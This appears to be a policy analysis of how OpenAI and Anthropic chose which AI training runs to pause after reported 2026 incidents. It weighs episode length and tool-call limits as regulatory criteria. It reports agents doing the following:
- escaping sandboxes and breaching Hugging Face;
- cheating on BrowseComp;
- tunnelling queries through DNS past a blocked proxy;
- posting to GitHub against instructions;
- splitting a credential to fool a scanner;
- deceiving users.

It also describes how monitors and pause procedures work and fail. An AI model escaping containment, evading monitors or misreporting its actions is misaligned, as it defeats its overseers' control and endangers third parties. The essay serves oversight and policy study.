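The schedule would work better if regulators knew how much a longer training horizon adds to a model's time horizon. Nobody appears to have published data on this. METR measured DeepSeek-R1 with a harness that supplied tools, although R1's RL used single answers without tools. So a model can have a measurable time horizon after RL with no tool calls, but one example isn't enough to establish how the two quantities are related. The experiments with different turn limits, by Shen and colleagues and by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, measured success on web and app tasks without comparing it to human working time. *KLong* reports 8.9 hours per test task, but this is the time the agent spent, which METR's measure doesn't count.

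A developer could fill the gap by training three copies of one model with the same compute but different limits on tool calls per episode, such as 10, 50 and 200. Running METR's tasks on all three would take about 3,000 test runs. The wide confidence intervals would matter less than they do for a single model, because every copy would attempt the same tasks and an error in the human times would shift all three horizons in the same direction. The comparison could still fail if the copies cheated at different rates.

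## How OpenAI and Anthropic drew the line when they paused training in 2026

In 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide which of their training runs could continue. Both could read their own logs and settings, so they could have sorted runs by episode length, tool calls or reward horizon without the verification problems an outside inspector would face.

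### The incidents in July

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, broke into the platform Hugging Face. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. They escaped onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of tests and breached three companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also noted this disclosure.

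These were evaluations, so a cap on training episodes would not have applied to them. The companies paused training anyway because agents in training run on similar infrastructure and have similar opportunities to escape.

### OpenAI's lines in July and August

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). This would have stopped tool-using RL training too, because RL has to run the model to generate rollouts. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately.

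This line depends on what a run could do, so a run that allows one web request falls on the same side as one that allows 600. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model, even if the model makes no tool calls. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made no tool calls in training, but its grader compiled and ran the model's programs, so this rule would cover it.

OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment", a line drawn mainly by the model's purpose. OpenAI did not explain why purpose should matter, and an experimental model with the same tools and abilities could presumably escape just as easily. Outsiders would also find purpose hard to check, since a developer can decide after training whether to release a model. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the same pause as covering "certain frontier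 training (including certain training for Astra)", which is even vaguer. OpenAI later placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer, while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Size is the criterion closest to the compute thresholds in the draft treaty, but OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP. A company can identify its own largest run without such a figure, but a law would need one.

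Run size soon stopped determining which training stayed paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. By then the main criterion was apparently whether a run's computing environment met the new standard. OpenAI had applied a similar test to the Astra model since 7 August, when it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, so a workload's purpose still affected when it moved.

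Alongside the pauses, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations "involving tools for models of Sol capability or higher". Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI does not define "Sol capability", and METR's time horizon could not easily supply a definition, because METR's estimates for Sol vary widely depending on how cheating is scored. OpenAI can probably apply the rule by treating every successor to Sol as covered.

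None of these lines uses episode length, the number of tool calls or reward delay, and neither post gives a figure for any of them.

### Anthropic's line

In a 31 August post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An environment here means a set of training tasks with their tools, files and grader.

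This criterion is finer than OpenAI's, because one training run usually mixes many environments. A developer could stop the software-repair tasks in a run and continue the single-answer tasks, and an inspector could examine environments one at a time. But somebody has to rank the environments to decide which are "higher-risk", and an outsider can't tell from the phrase alone what the ranking depends on. Episode length could be one factor, since an agent with six hours has more chances to find a way out of its sandbox (the sealed area where the model's code runs) than one that must stop after ten calls. Network access, the kind of task and the quality of the sandbox could matter more.

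Two companies could rank the same environment differently, and both would be reporting honestly.

### The agent that asked about France

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was looking for information about someone who had written a blog post. It was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* recounts the incident from OpenAI's report. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web searching, and looked through the test's data for the answer. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the attempt.

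The agent next found that the Domain Name System (DNS), which looks up internet addresses, could still reach the outside world. The agent used a public service to pass questions to a chatbot through address lookups. The first attempts failed, but after the agent lengthened its script's waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, it received the answer "The capital of France is Paris". It sent 18 more questions the same way, including four about other ways to reach the web.

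OpenAI stopped that run and abandoned the model. It then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

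OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to training, evaluation and inference alike, OpenAI could have continued to train its best models on long answers without tools. If it applies only to inference, all training of those models had to stop, which is how Business Standard read it. OpenAI's statement also did not list what "defined broadly" included. It presumably covers a sub-agent or a script as well as a search, which would settle some of the disputes over what counts as a tool call.

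The phrase "most capable models" is no clearer. A few days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions and gone beyond what they had authorised. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI said that the pause did not cover this model. Its training may already have finished, but outsiders would probably have assumed that the pause covered the next flagship.

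OpenAI also noted that the reward "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so an inspector who read the reward rule before the run would have found nothing wrong with it on this point. A declared horizon would probably not have warned anyone either. A cap on tool calls might have ended the attempt early, but the agent used scripts, and one script can send 18 questions.

### Which runs each line would have stopped

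The table applies the lines to the three hypothetical runs from the first section. Two of those runs make 40 tool calls and differ only in whether the reward comes once at the end or after each call. They share a column because they fall on the same side of every line. The November line comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which concludes that the company should train frontier models with no live internet access.

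| Line | Criterion | One long answer, no tools | 40 tool calls, either reward scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Code execution or internet tools | Continues, unless something runs its code | Stops if the tools run code or could reach the internet |
| OpenAI, two weeks | Purpose of the model | Stops if the model is meant for release | Stops if the model is meant for release |
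| OpenAI, until 28 August | Size of the run | Stops if it is the largest | Stops if it is the largest |
| Anthropic, August | Risk of the environment | Probably continues | Depends on the tools and tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Capability and tool use | Unclear for the most capable models | Stops for the most capable models |
| OpenAI, November | Live internet access | Continues | Continues if the tools are offline |

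The companies were worried about what an agent might do during the run, and the timing of the reward hardly matters for that. Cohen and Osogami are also concerned with what a finished agent will do once people use it. A credit-assignment horizon is evidence about the finished agent, so it is only a weak objection that neither company chose it.

The November line is the closest to BoMAI, Cohen's agent in a sealed room, because it limits what the agent can reach and allows an episode of any length. OpenAI uses restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and it has its strongest models try to break out. The resemblance ends after training, when employees can give a model that has passed a safety review access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and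 on monitoring.

### What OpenAI proposed to track

OpenAI came closest to discussing horizon in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The document describes an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access to the model but did not say that it stopped training.

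In one case, OpenAI set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and submitted its work on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running.

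The hour-long search is the best evidence in these posts that length matters, because a 30-minute limit would have ended that attempt. The Hugging Face attack also took a long time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. They did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that. A one-day limit on the whole evaluation would have ended it before the breach, but a limit on each agent might not have, if others could have continued the work.

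OpenAI built a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can pause a session, and made new tests from the failures, instead of setting a limit. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. That training presumably needed long rollouts, so a strict cap on episode length would have made it harder.

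OpenAI wrote in the post that a useful evaluation should match the "distribution and horizon length" of the model's work in real use. A regulator could make this measurable by asking developers to report how long their agents run in training, in testing and after release, all in the same unit. If an agent was trained and tested on runs of 50 tool calls but made 5,000 per run for customers, the report would show the gap. OpenAI did not propose such a report or give any lengths.

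OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. Developers should remove exploitable tasks from the training data, keep tamper-proof transcripts and prevent automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. Only one reported guideline resembles a threshold on a training quantity. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this awareness blocks the run. A test-awareness figure would help a regulator decide how far to trust a capability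 test.

The reported guidelines don't include episode length, tool calls or reward delay, but a safety case could. If a developer argues that its monitoring will catch an escape in time, a reader would want to know how long the agents run. The tamper-proof transcripts would also preserve the records an inspector would need for such counts.

### Self-imposed pauses and outside rules

OpenAI reported that its pause was very expensive and delayed its research, but the company itself chose the criterion, interpreted it and decided when the pause was over. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying the company "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Axios also reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its controls, and withdrew the promise in February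 2026.

Vague wording does less harm inside a company than it would in a law. In September, an OpenAI engineer who was unsure whether a script counted as tool use could ask and leave the run off in the meantime. A developer under a legal ban would have its lawyers look for the narrowest reading of "defined broadly". The pauses were also short. A company can stop nearly everything for 11 days, but a permanent rule needs a more exact boundary because it has to leave room for ordinary work.

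The September incident, which the public knows about because OpenAI published it, shows that an internal rule can fail even when the company wants it to work. In August OpenAI had said that, after a highest-priority alert, its teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically, and nobody was sure whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

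OpenAI has since tightened the procedure. Under the guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped on 20 September, when somebody acknowledged the alert quickly. A newer system called Control Room can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody would still have had to give the order. The guidelines would also let each of several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, veto a run. All of them would be employees, though OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board may oversee such decisions.

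Governments have so far offered advice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies published practices on 16 October for handling incidents in training and evaluation. They advise developers to restart a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, which leaves the decision with the developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found their own standards body by early 2027.
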